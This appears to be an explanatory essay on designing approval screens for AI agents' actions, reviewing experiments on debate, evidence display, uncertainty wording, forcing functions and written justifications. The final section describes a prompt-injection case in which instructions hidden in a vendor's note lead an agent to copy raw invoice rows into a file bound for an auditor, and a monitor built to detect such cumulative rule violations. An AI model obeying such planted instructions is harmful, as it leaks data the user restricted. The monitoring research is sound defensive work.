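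In a study by Rahman and colleagues, 77.5% of judges with mainstream views who started with the wrong answer corrected it when a consultant argued against it. But when a consultant argued against a right answer, 60.5% of judges abandoned it. Debates changed fewer answers, with judges correcting about 43% of wrong answers and abandoning 13% of right ones.

Suppose an approver is inclined to approve every deletion, and objections change their mind at these rates. As in the earlier examples, approving a harmful request counts as a loss of 20 and refusing a good one as a loss of 1.

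| What the approver hears | Harmful requests refused | Good requests refused | Average loss if half are harmful | Average loss if 2% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No objection | 0% | 0% | 10.00 | 0.40 |
| One-sided case for refusing | 77.5% | 60.5% | 2.55 | 0.68 |
| Debate | 43% | 13% | 5.74 | 0.36 |

Like the red warning in the earlier example, the one-sided objector helps a lot when half of the requests are harmful but is worse than having no objector when only 2% are. Debate is still slightly better than nothing at 2%, but it saves only 0.04 per request. If refusing a good request wastes a minute of work, that saving is equivalent to about two and a half seconds of the approver's time, far less than the 11 minutes the debates took.

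These figures are only illustrative. Some are based on a few dozen sessions about COVID-19, and a real approver could weigh the agent's reasons against the objection. Approvers would also learn that the objector was nearly always wrong. They would then refuse fewer good requests, but would probably also ignore the rare correct objection, much as the groups in Chiang and colleagues' experiment stopped listening to a devil's advocate that repeated itself.

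Designers can avoid much of this by letting the objector stay silent. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) gives the second model a role closer to verifying an answer than to arguing against it, although its aim is to produce better training signals for AI models and it involves no human approver. On an approval screen, a model could check each deletion and object only when it found a specific problem. If its objections were as informative as the recent read in the access log, and it didn't invent problems, the average loss would fall to the same 0.178, about half the figure for debate.

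## Showing evidence and uncertainty without a verdict

An objector tells the approver what to conclude, even if it objects only when it finds a problem. A screen could instead show what the software found, such as the read recorded in the access log, and leave the conclusion to the approver. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed test of this idea, a study of fact-checking at Google DeepMind.

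### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

Jain and colleagues took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini models had given to users. Skilled raters had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. A fact-checking model then split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran the model 50 times per sentence, used the most common verdict, and measured the model's confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict.

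The model judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. People recruited online, working without its help, were right 75.1% of the time, or 80.6% when several of them voted on each sentence. But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the model only 60.5%. When Jain and colleagues sent those 280 sentences to people and let the model decide the rest, accuracy over the whole set rose to 89.3%.

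This kind of routing misses mistakes the model makes confidently. The published percentages imply that the model made about 236 mistakes, about 125 of them in sentences it decided alone. An agent that never opened the access log could likewise be very confident that the storage folder is unused. If its confidence determined which requests people saw, they might never see this one.

### Ten groups of raters

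In the next round, Jain and colleagues divided people into ten groups of about 72. One group worked without help. Eight saw different parts of the model's output, which could include search results, quotations from web pages, reasoning, a verdict and a confidence figure. The last group saw a simple form of debate, with two full outputs supporting opposite verdicts.

Search results with quotations were the only kind of help that significantly raised average accuracy on the 280 doubtful sentences. When the model's hidden verdict was right, people who saw this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the hidden verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, a difference that could be chance. The evidence therefore helped people without making them repeat the model's mistakes.

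Verdicts had a more mixed effect. People who saw the quotations, the reasoning and the verdict were right 86% of the time when the model was right, the best result of any group. But when the model was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help, as did people who saw a verdict with a confidence figure and no reasoning. A verdict alone didn't cause a statistically significant drop, so the case against showing only a verdict is weaker than the case against showing one with a justification.

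Search results without quotations neither misled people nor helped them. The debate didn't help either, but it was twice as long as any other output, so people may have ignored it.

An approval request always reveals at least part of the agent's verdict, because a request to delete a folder shows that the agent proposes deleting it. A designer can still leave out the word "unused" and the agent's argument for deletion, and show the dates, the access log and the backup status instead.

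Leaving out the verdict works only if the software is better at finding facts than at interpreting them. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the quotations may have been accurate and useful even where the model drew the wrong conclusion from them. Similarly, if an agent found the recent read in the log but wrongly attributed it to a virus scanner, showing the log entry alone would help. If the agent never opened the log, leaving out its verdict wouldn't supply the missing fact.

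### What practice changed

Jain and colleagues then gave the search results and quotations to more people, so that several could vote on each doubtful sentence. The votes were right on 84.5% of these sentences. Combining them with the model's verdicts on the rest gave 91.3% accuracy over the whole set, compared with 89.3% for routing without assistance and 87.7% for the model alone.

Some of that last two-point gain may have come from practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, people working without help averaged 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1% at the start, and routing without assistance reached 90.3%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full output, with its verdict and confidence figure, now made people less accurate than no help. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they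 measured accuracy, so routing would probably be slightly less accurate on new sentences.

An approver who has answered hundreds of requests is more like the practised raters than the new ones. But the raters could search the web themselves, so the quotations saved them work that they could learn to do well. An approver can't know from practice who read a particular folder three days ago, and would have to learn to check the log each time.

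It is also unclear how far the routing result extends to other tasks. Shi and colleagues studied safety tasks, including unsafe plans written for agents, and tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and assisted or unassisted human judgement. Even with the best routing rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points lower than relying only on the human or the AI, whichever was more accurate. Both kinds of help in the study showed people answers from the model. When the model was wrong, panels without help were right about 37% of the time, compared with 21% for panels choosing among three candidate answers. Shi and colleagues didn't test showing evidence without answers, but they call it a promising place to start.

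### Reading the sources or an explanation

Sources take longer to read than a model's explanation. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the extra reading helps people judge claims. They recruited 80 people and used claims that other people had written to be hard to check against Wikipedia. Each person judged 20 claims under one of five conditions: no help, ten Wikipedia passages, a short explanation by ChatGPT of why the claim was true or false, ChatGPT's arguments for both verdicts, or the passages and the one-sided explanation together.

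People without help were right 59% of the time. The passages raised this to 73% and the one-sided explanation raised it to 74%. People spent two and a half minutes on each claim with the passages and one minute with the explanation. But when the explanation was wrong, people were right only 35% of the time, worse than with no help.

Hearing both sides prevented many of these mistakes but caused others. In the next table, the verdict in the one-sided explanation stands in for an agent's request, so agreeing with a wrong verdict corresponds to approving a harmful action. The d′ values, calculated from the groups' average accuracy, measure how well people distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones.

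| What people saw | Agreed with right verdicts | Agreed with wrong verdicts | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of one verdict | 87% | 65% | 0.74 |
| Arguments for both verdicts | 73% | 44% | 0.76 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 46% | 0.91 |
| Passages and explanation of one verdict | 87% | 57% | 0.95 |

Showing people arguments for both verdicts barely changed how well they could tell right verdicts from wrong ones (d′). They agreed with fewer wrong verdicts mainly because they agreed with fewer verdicts overall. The passages seem to have improved people's judgement, but each group had only 16 people, so the difference could be chance.

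Asking the model to argue both sides also led it to make things up. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third on the all-time wins list. The model said he was third when arguing for the claim and, correctly, fifth when arguing against it. A reader who saw only the two arguments could not tell which number came from Wikipedia.

*From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that more explanation doesn't necessarily help. Participants predicted either people's incomes or whether defendants would reoffend, with recommendations from a simple statistical model. GPT-4 wrote a comment on each fact in the case, such as the person's education, explaining how it might support the recommendation. The comments didn't significantly change accuracy among the 134 people on the income task or the 150 on the reoffending task, whether participants saw them one at a time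 or all at once.

The comments contained no new evidence. GPT-4 worked from the same facts participants already had and was told to justify the recommendation whether or not it was right. A longer explanation of why the storage folder looks unused would have the same limitation.

Li and colleagues got better results by choosing which comments to show. Their software first combined the recommendation with a prediction of what a person would decide alone, then picked comments likely to move the participant towards the combined answer. Accuracy rose and overreliance fell. But the software was using the comments to steer people towards its own verdict, so the method could mislead them when that verdict is wrong.

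### Do people open the evidence?

A link to the access log helps only approvers who follow it. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which people clicked on an AI system's sources 10% to 28% of the time. In the paper's experiment, 208 people saw claims from fact-checking websites. Each claim came with an AI verdict, a certainty percentage and two documents that opened on the same screen. For each of eight claims, people could use the AI's verdict or do more research.

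This choice resembles an approver's more than a choice between true and false does. Warren and colleagues adopted it after a trial run in which people deciding whether claims were true read the documents and ignored the AI. They also limited people to five minutes per claim.

Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim and only three never opened any. Participants without an explanation opened all the documents 83% of the time, while those with one did so a little over half the time. An explanation apparently satisfied some readers who would otherwise have checked. Putting the log entry on the approval screen therefore seems better than linking to it, but a fluent summary beside it may mean fewer approvers read the entry itself.

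People used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and the explanations made no significant difference to either figure. Every participant could open the documents, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the documents improved decisions. Some participants trusted documents with statistics more, even though the researchers had removed the names of the sources. An approver might similarly give too much weight to a precise-looking figure from an unreliable log.

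### Evidence for each option

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes removing the AI's recommendation. The paper compares two friends who help with hard decisions. Bluster always says what to do and then defends that advice, while Prudence asks what you are considering and gives evidence for and against it. At a talk, three people in an audience of more than 100 preferred Bluster.

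Miller calls the second approach *evaluative AI*. The software may narrow down the options, but it doesn't pick one. The user chooses which options to examine, and the software shows the evidence for and against each. For the storage folder, the options might be to delete it, move it to cheaper storage or leave it alone. The recent read counts against deleting the folder but hardly against moving it. A yes-or-no request to delete doesn't include the option of moving it.

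Miller intends the approach for decisions that are important and infrequent enough for people to explore. This rules out most approval requests in a coding job that produces dozens of them, but the approach could suit the occasional deletion of a large folder.

The most favourable test is in *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024). In it, 302 people judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw a model's answer and the evidence for it. Another saw the evidence for and against each price but no answer. A third saw the evidence for the model's answer without being told which answer it supported.

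The evidence came from a calculation called *weight of evidence*. For each fact about the house, the software divides how common the fact is at one price level by how common it is at the others, then takes the logarithm of that ratio. A positive weight supports that price level, and a negative one counts against it. The same division gave the ratio of 8 for the recent read in the earlier example.

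People who saw evidence for every price repeated 53% of the model's wrong answers, compared with 74% for people who saw a recommendation. They also rejected more of its right answers, 24% compared with 18%. By the same calculation as before, d′ rises from 0.28 to 0.61, so they seem to have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, as well as more sceptical. They took no longer to do the task. The group with unlabelled evidence did poorly, rejecting 41% of right answers, because people often couldn't tell what the evidence supported.

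Half of the model's answers in the experiment were wrong by design. If only 2% had been wrong, and repeating a wrong answer were 20 times as bad as rejecting a right one, the extra rejections of right answers would have cancelled out most of the benefit. People could also be misled without a recommendation. In a smaller follow-up, all the evidence for one house pointed to a medium price, and everyone chose medium even though the true price was high.

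Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no benefit. The experiment was preregistered, meaning the researcher fixed the analysis in advance. In it, 375 people estimated the chance that each of four people earned more than the median income. One group had no help, one had a recommendation, one had evidence for and against, and one had both the recommendation and the evidence. A fifth group, the closest to Miller's proposal, could open the evidence with two buttons.

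The quality of the estimates didn't differ significantly between the groups. People who had to press buttons to see the evidence had the worst average score and took about 52 seconds per estimate, compared with 41 for people without help. About 63% of the button group opened the evidence in every round. The statistical model behind the evidence was only slightly better than the participants, so they had little to gain from it. Another difference is that Le and colleagues displayed their evidence automatically. Both differences could help explain the conflicting results, and the second is another reason to put important counterevidence directly on the screen.

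Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, suggest that leaving out a recommendation can matter even when accuracy stays the same. Their 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, some with help from a model that was right 70% of the time. Every form of help that included a recommendation made people accept a theme on weaker evidence. People who could explore the evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same standard as people working alone. They took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for people given only a recommendation. Neither sensitivity (d′) nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups. People who knew more about the task were better at it, but a recommendation lowered their standard just as much.

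### A table used by intelligence analysts

Richards Heuer of the CIA developed *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* for intelligence analysts in the 1970s, long before evaluative AI. The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item fits each explanation. Items that fit every explanation don't help choose between them. The analyst favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most in its favour, which is meant to counter confirmation bias.

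| Evidence | "Nobody uses this folder" | "A program still uses this folder" |
|---|---|---|
| No new files for 14 months | Fits | Fits, if the program only reads files |
| Large folder | Fits | Fits |
| Read three days ago | Fits poorly | Fits |

The table is useful because it shows that the agent's main evidence, the age of the newest file, doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

Trials of the method have been less encouraging. In a 2008 study by Lehner and colleagues, 24 people assessed evidence about an explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa. The method reduced people's bias towards evidence for the explanation they already preferred, but only if they had no professional experience of analysis. In a 2019 study, Dhami, Belton and Mandel randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not. Analysts trained in it skipped some steps. The evidence that it reduced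 confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent and less accurate.

One weakness of the marks is that they don't account for how likely each explanation was to begin with. In the table, "a program still uses this folder" ranks first because nothing counts against it, even though about six in seven deletions of recently read folders were harmless in the earlier worked example. Le and colleagues avoided the problem by using equal numbers of low-, medium- and high-priced houses, but a designer can't balance real requests this way.

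The marks also don't show how much damage a mistake would do. Refusing is still right in the worked example because a wrongful deletion is 20 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. If it were only five times as bad, the table would look the same, but the approver should refuse only when the risk is above 16.7%, so the 14% risk after a recent read would be acceptable.

### Numbers, hedges and named unknowns

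Designers could show the agent's uncertainty as a number, a hedge such as "probably", or a statement of exactly what is unknown. Numbers affect people even when they don't indicate accuracy. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, the AI's certainty was above 50% for half the claims and below 50% for the rest, but its verdicts were right equally often in both halves. People used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones.

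It was reasonable for participants to follow the number, because they could not have known it was uninformative. Approvers would be in the same position if nobody had compared an agent's confidence with its results. Shi and colleagues measured how well two models' stated confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Claude Sonnet scored 0.73 and Gemini 0.68.

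Accurate confidence figures don't always help. In Jain and colleagues' study, the figures matched the model's real accuracy fairly well, but people who saw them beside a verdict still relied on the verdict too much. In Benk and Miller's study, people lowered their standard of evidence most when the recommendation came with an explanation and signs of uncertainty. Because the two appeared together, it isn't clear which was responsible, but the signs of uncertainty didn't prevent the shift.

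There is some evidence that verbal hedges help. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with the help of an AI search engine. When its answers began with words like "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with them less often and gave more accurate answers themselves. The impersonal version, "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant. If an agent hedged every request, the hedge would be a generic warning that didn't help people tell good requests from bad ones.

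Warren and colleagues also ran the closest test of telling people what is unknown. One group saw explanations that described which passages agreed or conflicted and how this affected the AI's certainty. For a claim about wind turbines, for example, the explanation quoted a line that contradicted the claim and two phrases that seemed to match it. People used 32% of the AI's wrong verdicts with these explanations, 39% with ordinary explanations and 36% with none, but the differences weren't significant. Some participants found the explanations contradictory and confusing.

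Explanations like these also have to be true of the model they describe. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a thesis by one of the researchers on that experiment, points out that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching how the model reached its answer. An approver can check a statement about the access log, however, without knowing anything about the model.

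For the storage folder, the three forms might look like this.

| Form | What the screen might read |
|---|---|
| Number | "Chance that deleting this folder is safe: 86%." |
| Verbal hedge | "I'm not sure, but this folder is probably unused." |
| Named unknown | "Something read this folder three days ago. The agent has not checked which account it was." |

The 86% chance is correct for the worked example, but an approver could easily misread it as reassuring. With those costs, the approver should refuse anything below 95.2%, so a designer who shows the chance would need to show that threshold too.

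The hedge "probably unused" is too vague for this decision. It fits both the 98% chance of safety before anyone checks the log, when the approver should approve, and the 86% chance after someone finds the recent read, when the approver should refuse.

The named unknown gives the approver a way to check the matter and possibly settle it, but doesn't indicate how worried to be. The explanations in Warren and colleagues' experiment only described conflicts between documents that people could already read, without identifying anything else that would resolve them. Their null result is therefore a reason to doubt that describing uncertainty in more detail will help by itself, but only weak evidence about messages that specify which account to look up.

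## Making the approver reason before deciding

Even a message that names the exact account to look up won't help if the approver clicks past it. Designers can add a step that people have to complete before they go on. Researchers call this a *cognitive forcing function*. They took the idea from medicine, where examples include checklists, a pause before settling on a diagnosis, and a requirement that the doctor explicitly rule out an alternative.

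A designer could ask the approver whether anybody uses the storage folder before showing the agent's claim that it is unused. The designer could also disable the approve button for half a minute, hide the agent's reasoning until the approver asks for it, or require the approver to answer a question or type a reason for the decision. A delay only gives the approver time to think, whereas a question directs their attention to something specific.

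### Choosing first, waiting or asking for help

Much of the research on forcing functions for AI advice starts from an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), reported in *To Trust or to Think*. They suspected that people rarely study each suggestion an AI makes and instead decide whether to follow it based on their general opinion of the AI, taking the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. Interrupting people might make them read the explanation.

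The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates to remove and then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Each person tried two versions of the task. Some versions had no AI, and others showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. In the forcing versions, people had to choose for themselves, wait 30 seconds, or press a button before they saw the same suggestion and explanation. The table gives the results for the ingredient to remove.

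| Version | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Right when the AI was wrong | Right over all meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 64% | 8% | 56% |
| Suggestion after a forcing step | 48% | 27% | 57% |

The forcing steps made people follow fewer wrong suggestions, but restored less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. For the complete answer, including the replacement, the share of people who followed the wrong suggestion fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance. Results did not differ significantly between the steps, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first over a plain delay.

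Accuracy over all the meals barely changed. The published averages imply that people accepted about 72% of right suggestions without a forcing step and 67% with one. Calculated as in earlier sections, d′ rises from 0.22 to 0.49. People seem to have become somewhat better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, and more sceptical of both.

A quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, far more than the 2% of harmful deletions in the worked example. At that example's base rate and losses, those acceptance rates would give an average loss of 0.53 without the forcing step and 0.52 with it. If the unit is a minute of lost work, the forcing step saves about one second per request. A 30-second wait would add 0.5 to the loss, which is more than the 0.40 lost by approving everything unread. An approver could do other work during the wait, but then they wouldn't be thinking about the folder.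 Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing steps only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision.

### Who dislikes the extra step, and who benefits

People rated the forcing versions as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64 for the versions that showed the suggestion at once). They were also slightly less keen to use them often (3.62 compared with 3.78), though the difference wasn't significant. The better evidence of dislike is that people who liked and trusted a version more tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong. A firm that chose its approval screen by asking staff which they preferred could therefore pick the one with which they catch the fewest mistakes.

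Buçinca and colleagues also split the participants by *need for cognition*, a measure of how much someone enjoys demanding thought. They concluded that forcing steps mainly help people who already enjoy thinking, though their results are less clear. When the AI was wrong, the share who chose the right ingredient to remove rose significantly in both halves, from 8% to 29% among people high in need for cognition and from 9% to 26% among the rest. The share who gave the complete answer rose from 2% to 11% in the high half, but only from 3% to 6% in the low half, a rise that could be due to chance. The researchers tested each half separately and reported no test of whether one had gained more than the other.

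Among people who saw the suggestion at once, those with a high need for cognition, meaning they enjoy thinking, followed 77% of the wrong suggestions. The others followed 50%, but more often made a different mistake of their own. In a later study of puzzles solved with a chatbot, however, people with a high need for cognition rejected wrong answers more often, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Whether an approver enjoys thinking is therefore a poor basis for deciding which screen to give them.

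Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* suggests that people in high-stakes jobs may tolerate forcing steps better, since the participants who benefited in the meal experiment were those inclined to reason. But these participants, who were high in need for cognition, also trusted and liked the forcing versions significantly less than the ordinary ones, while the others showed no such drop.

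### From interruptions to questions

The meal experiment is evidence for interrupting people, but any benefit from asking them for objections needs separate support. Later writers sometimes misdescribe the experiment. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), for example, say it required people to consider why an AI suggestion might be wrong, but none of its three steps did that.

Researchers have since tried steps that guide the user's thinking more closely. Ghosh and colleagues recount that de Jong and colleagues reduced overreliance by leaving out part of the AI's explanation, so that people had to work out the rest. Kazemitabaar and colleagues found that novice programmers did best when they had to reason through a program's structure step by step before seeing the AI's code. However, those programmers were there to learn, while an approver usually wants to finish a job.

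In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) compared several ways of presenting AI advice, including explanations, confidence displays and reflective questions. They think the questions led people to examine the AI's reasoning more critically. Visual explanations made no significant difference, and people may have relied on them without checking whether the AI was right.

Most of this work concerns single decisions. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that researchers have paid less attention to continuous work with AI tools, where people want to keep their flow. Approving an agent's actions has features of both. The approver answers yes or no each time, but the request interrupts other work and may concern one step of a plan they have hardly read.

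### Four ways to review a plan

Ghosh and colleagues ran the closest test of forcing functions on AI plans. In sessions of about an hour, 214 people in Britain and the United States each reviewed five pieces of writing by GPT-4o. For each piece, they saw the assignment, the AI's plan and a finished draft that followed the plan.

Three of the five plans contained a planted error. The plan for analysing reviews of a productivity app had a wrong step, the plan for tidying up council minutes lacked a necessary step, and the plan for summarising a news article included irrelevant steps. The plans for a short library notice, used as a warm-up, and a persuasive essay were sound. The drafts followed the plans, so an error in a plan also affected its draft.

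Participants rated how ready the work was, completed the forcing step for their group, rated the work again and wrote feedback. The researchers then checked the feedback to see whether participants had identified the planted error or, for a sound plan, found nothing wrong.

In the assumptions group (45 people), participants opened at least one step of the plan and identified what the AI had assumed, either by choosing from a short list or by writing their own answer. One step in the plan for the library notice was to list the three upgrades "clearly and concisely". The options for that step included the assumption that brevity helps readers grasp each upgrade, and a less plausible one, that technical detail makes a notice more trustworthy. The what-if group (50 people) picked the most critical step and wrote what would happen if it failed or changed. Another 59 people did both exercises,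 and 60 only pressed a button to proceed.

| Outcome | Assumptions compared with what-if | Assumptions compared with no exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a planted error (overreliance) | Significantly less often | No significant difference |
| Correct feedback over all tasks | Significantly more often | No significant difference |
| Rejected sound work (underreliance) | No significant difference | No significant difference |
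| Changed the readiness rating | More often, but not after adjusting for individuals | More often, but not after adjusting for individuals |

The overreliance result for assumptions and what-if has an effect size of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. Given the group sizes, this means a gap of at most about 20 percentage points in the share of planted errors missed. The result remained significant after correction for the six possible comparisons between groups.

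The experiment doesn't settle whether the exercise is better than a plain button, which is what a designer mostly needs to know. The what-if group gave correct feedback least often, even less often than the people who did no exercise. If the what-if exercise distracted people, the assumptions exercise could have beaten it without helping at all. But with only 45 and 60 people in the groups, the experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit over the plain button. The abstract's claim that assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance" is stronger than these comparisons support.

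After adjusting for the task and for differences between participants, the paper's appendix reports accuracy of 33% for assumptions, 42% for both exercises, 52% for no exercise and 58% for what-if. This reverses the unadjusted order, although Ghosh and colleagues call the two results consistent. A label may have been reversed, so that these are really the shares of wrong answers. That would also explain why the same analysis makes open-minded people look less accurate, but not why the gap between assumptions and what-if is 25 points in the adjusted figures and at most about 12 in the unadjusted ones. Until someone explains the discrepancy or repeats the experiment, the ranking deserves only modest confidence.

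Doing both exercises wasn't significantly better than doing one or neither, but participants rated the combination significantly more helpful than either exercise alone. Ratings for what-if and assumptions didn't differ significantly, although the abstract describes what-if as seeming more helpful. In separate interviews with 12 people, six preferred assumptions and four preferred what-if. Total mental workload was similar in all four groups, which suggests that a short question need not add much mental work, at least over five tasks.

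### Why naming assumptions might help

Ghosh and colleagues suggest that assumptions are easier to examine than imagined changes because they are already part of the plan. A reader can compare an assumption with the assignment. Imagining a change means working out its effects on all the later steps, which is hard to do in a quick review. One interviewee, unsure how to begin checking the analysis of app reviews, went back to a step of the plan and noticed that the AI seemed to assume access to information it didn't have.

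The two exercises also concern different quantities. Asking the approver what would happen if somebody still used the storage folder shows how bad a mistake would be, but not how likely it is. The answer, that a report or an invoice would fail, is much the same for a folder in use as for an unused one. Asking about the agent's assumption that a folder with no new files is unused addresses the likelihood, and could prompt the approver to think of programs that only read files. The approver needs both quantities for the earlier calculation, but the likelihood is usually the one that varies from one deletion to the next.

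The what-if exercise may also have directed people away from some of the errors. Someone looking for the most critical step has little reason to examine an irrelevant one, and can't select a step that is missing. Two of the three planted errors were of these kinds, so the exercise might work better for other kinds of errors.

All of this is conjecture, because the exercises differed in more than the kind of thinking they required. GPT-4o wrote the assumption questions for each step of each plan, and participants could answer by ticking a box. The what-if questions followed one template for every task, and the second of these required a written answer. People may have done better with assumptions because recognising a good point is easier than inventing one, or because the options told them something new. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving people specific options to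 tick for the what-if questions and having them write out the assumptions unaided.

If the benefit comes from the list of options, somebody has to write a good list for each approval request. If it comes from searching for assumptions, a fixed question on the approval screen, such as "What is the agent taking for granted about this folder?", could be enough. How well that question works would still depend on what the approver knows, as in the experiments on considering the opposite.

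### Reasons in writing

A screen can also make people write down why they are going ahead. The best-known evidence comes from doctors who prescribe antibiotics for coughs, colds and similar infections that antibiotics don't treat. In a trial that Meeker and colleagues published in 2016, the prescribing software at some practices showed an alert when a doctor ordered an antibiotic for such a diagnosis. The alert contained the guideline and a prompt to justify the order.

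According to the trial's protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, doctors had to write the reason in their own words, with no preset options. The reason then appeared in the patient's record. If a doctor left the box empty, the software entered a "no justification" line instead.

The review *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* reports that this cut inappropriate prescribing by 7.0 percentage points relative to the comparison practices (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1). In an earlier pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, prescribing for these diagnoses fell from 24.7% to 5.2% within a year, but the fall had no significant link to the justification alert or to either of the other measures tested. All the doctors had first completed a course on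 the guidelines. Without a comparison, anyone looking at the practices with the alert could have credited it with the entire drop.

The larger trial is good evidence that a justification prompt can change what busy professionals do, but weaker evidence that writing a reason makes them judge better. The alert appeared only when the diagnosis counted against the prescription, so the software had already picked out the doubtful prescriptions. The alert also displayed the guideline, and doctors may have responded to that. It asked for a reason in favour of the prescription, and in the quiz experiments by Koriat and colleagues, writing a reason in favour of an answer barely improved people's calibration.

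The alert may have worked largely because other people could read the record. *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a review of randomised trials in children, found that prescribing fell more consistently when doctors had to account for it or received feedback on it than when they only had a new digital tool. An approver who works alone and logs reasons that nobody reads does not have that audience.

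Typing also takes effort, and a screen that demands a reason only for approvals makes refusing the easier choice. If writing the reason costs the approver *k*, approving costs pH + k on average and refusing still costs (1 − p)B. The approver should then refuse when

p > (B − k)/(H + B).

If B is one minute of lost work and H is 20 times that, requiring a sentence that takes 20 seconds to write lowers the threshold from 4.8% to 3.2%. Requiring a reason that takes a full minute lowers it to zero, so refusing becomes better for the approver even when the request is harmless. The requirement changes the approver's response bias without improving discrimination between harmful and harmless requests.

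For the storage folder, the 20-second sentence wouldn't change any correct decision once the screen shows whether anything has read the folder recently. The risk is 14% with a recent read and 0.5% without one, and each stays on the same side of the threshold. In 1,000 requests, the approver would spend almost five hours justifying 886 deletions that they were right to approve. Asking for a reason only when someone wants to approve a deletion despite a recent read would avoid this and be closer to the antibiotic alert.

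Approvers can easily avoid the effort by not writing real reasons. Someone who has to justify dozens of deletions will probably paste in a phrase that fits them all, like "no longer needed". They could also have the agent draft the reason, so that the request and its justification both come from the agent. Either way, the box gets filled without anyone having thought about the folder. This can be worse than an empty box, because a colleague who reads the log later may assume that somebody checked.

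Rejecting short or repeated answers would catch the laziest cases, but people would soon learn to vary the wording. Leaving out ready-made options, as the antibiotic trial did, makes boilerplate slightly less convenient. A narrower question with a right answer, such as "Which account read this folder three days ago?", should help more than "Why is this safe?", which people can answer with almost anything. But if software can look up the account to check the answer, it could have shown the account to the approver. Typed answers are more useful for facts that only people know, such as whom the approver asked about the folder and what that person replied.

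A recorded reason can help whoever reviews a decision later, even if it didn't improve the decision. *Clinicians' Reasons for Non-Visit-Based, No-Infectious-Diagnosis-Documented Antibiotic Prescribing* argues that health systems should consider requiring reasons for antibiotic orders, partly because their records often don't show why a doctor prescribed the drug. If the approver notes that the accountant agreed to the deletion and the invoices fail next month, the firm will at least know whom to ask.

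## Where the counterevidence comes from and how it can be wrong

An approver can answer a question on the approval screen only from what they already know, and nobody at the firm knows offhand that something read the storage folder three days ago. To show that fact on the screen, a designer can get it from records of past activity, a second model that criticises the request (a critic), the agent itself, or a check of the real system just before the action.

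### Recorded facts

Hossain and colleagues' approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, gets its facts from a monitor separate from the agent. In their main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor summary totals only. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has allowed both the tool and the recipient, so the request breaks the user's rule only because of the rows the agent copied into the file several steps earlier.

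The monitor receives the calls the agent actually made, their effects and the user's restrictions, but never the agent's own account of its work. Whenever the agent reads, changes or shares something, the monitor records which data a file came from, where the agent copied it and who gained access. A new file inherits the history of everything the agent used to make it. Before a consequential action, the monitor computes the combined effect and returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record is too incomplete to tell, "unknown".

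Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor at 120 points where an agent was about to break a user's rule. It detected 107 of the violations (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. At 120 matching points where the action was harmless, it raised five false alerts and returned "unknown" twice. They then removed parts of the monitor to see which ones mattered. The table covers the 80 *cumulative* violations, which nobody could recognise from the last step alone.

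| Version of the monitor | Cumulative violations detected | False alerts on 120 harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 86.2% | 5 |
| Without the links between files and data | 60.0% | 6 |
| Without the cumulative record | 20.0% | 3 |
| Without the user's restrictions | 37.5% | 15 |
| With some events missing from the record | 63.8% | 8 |

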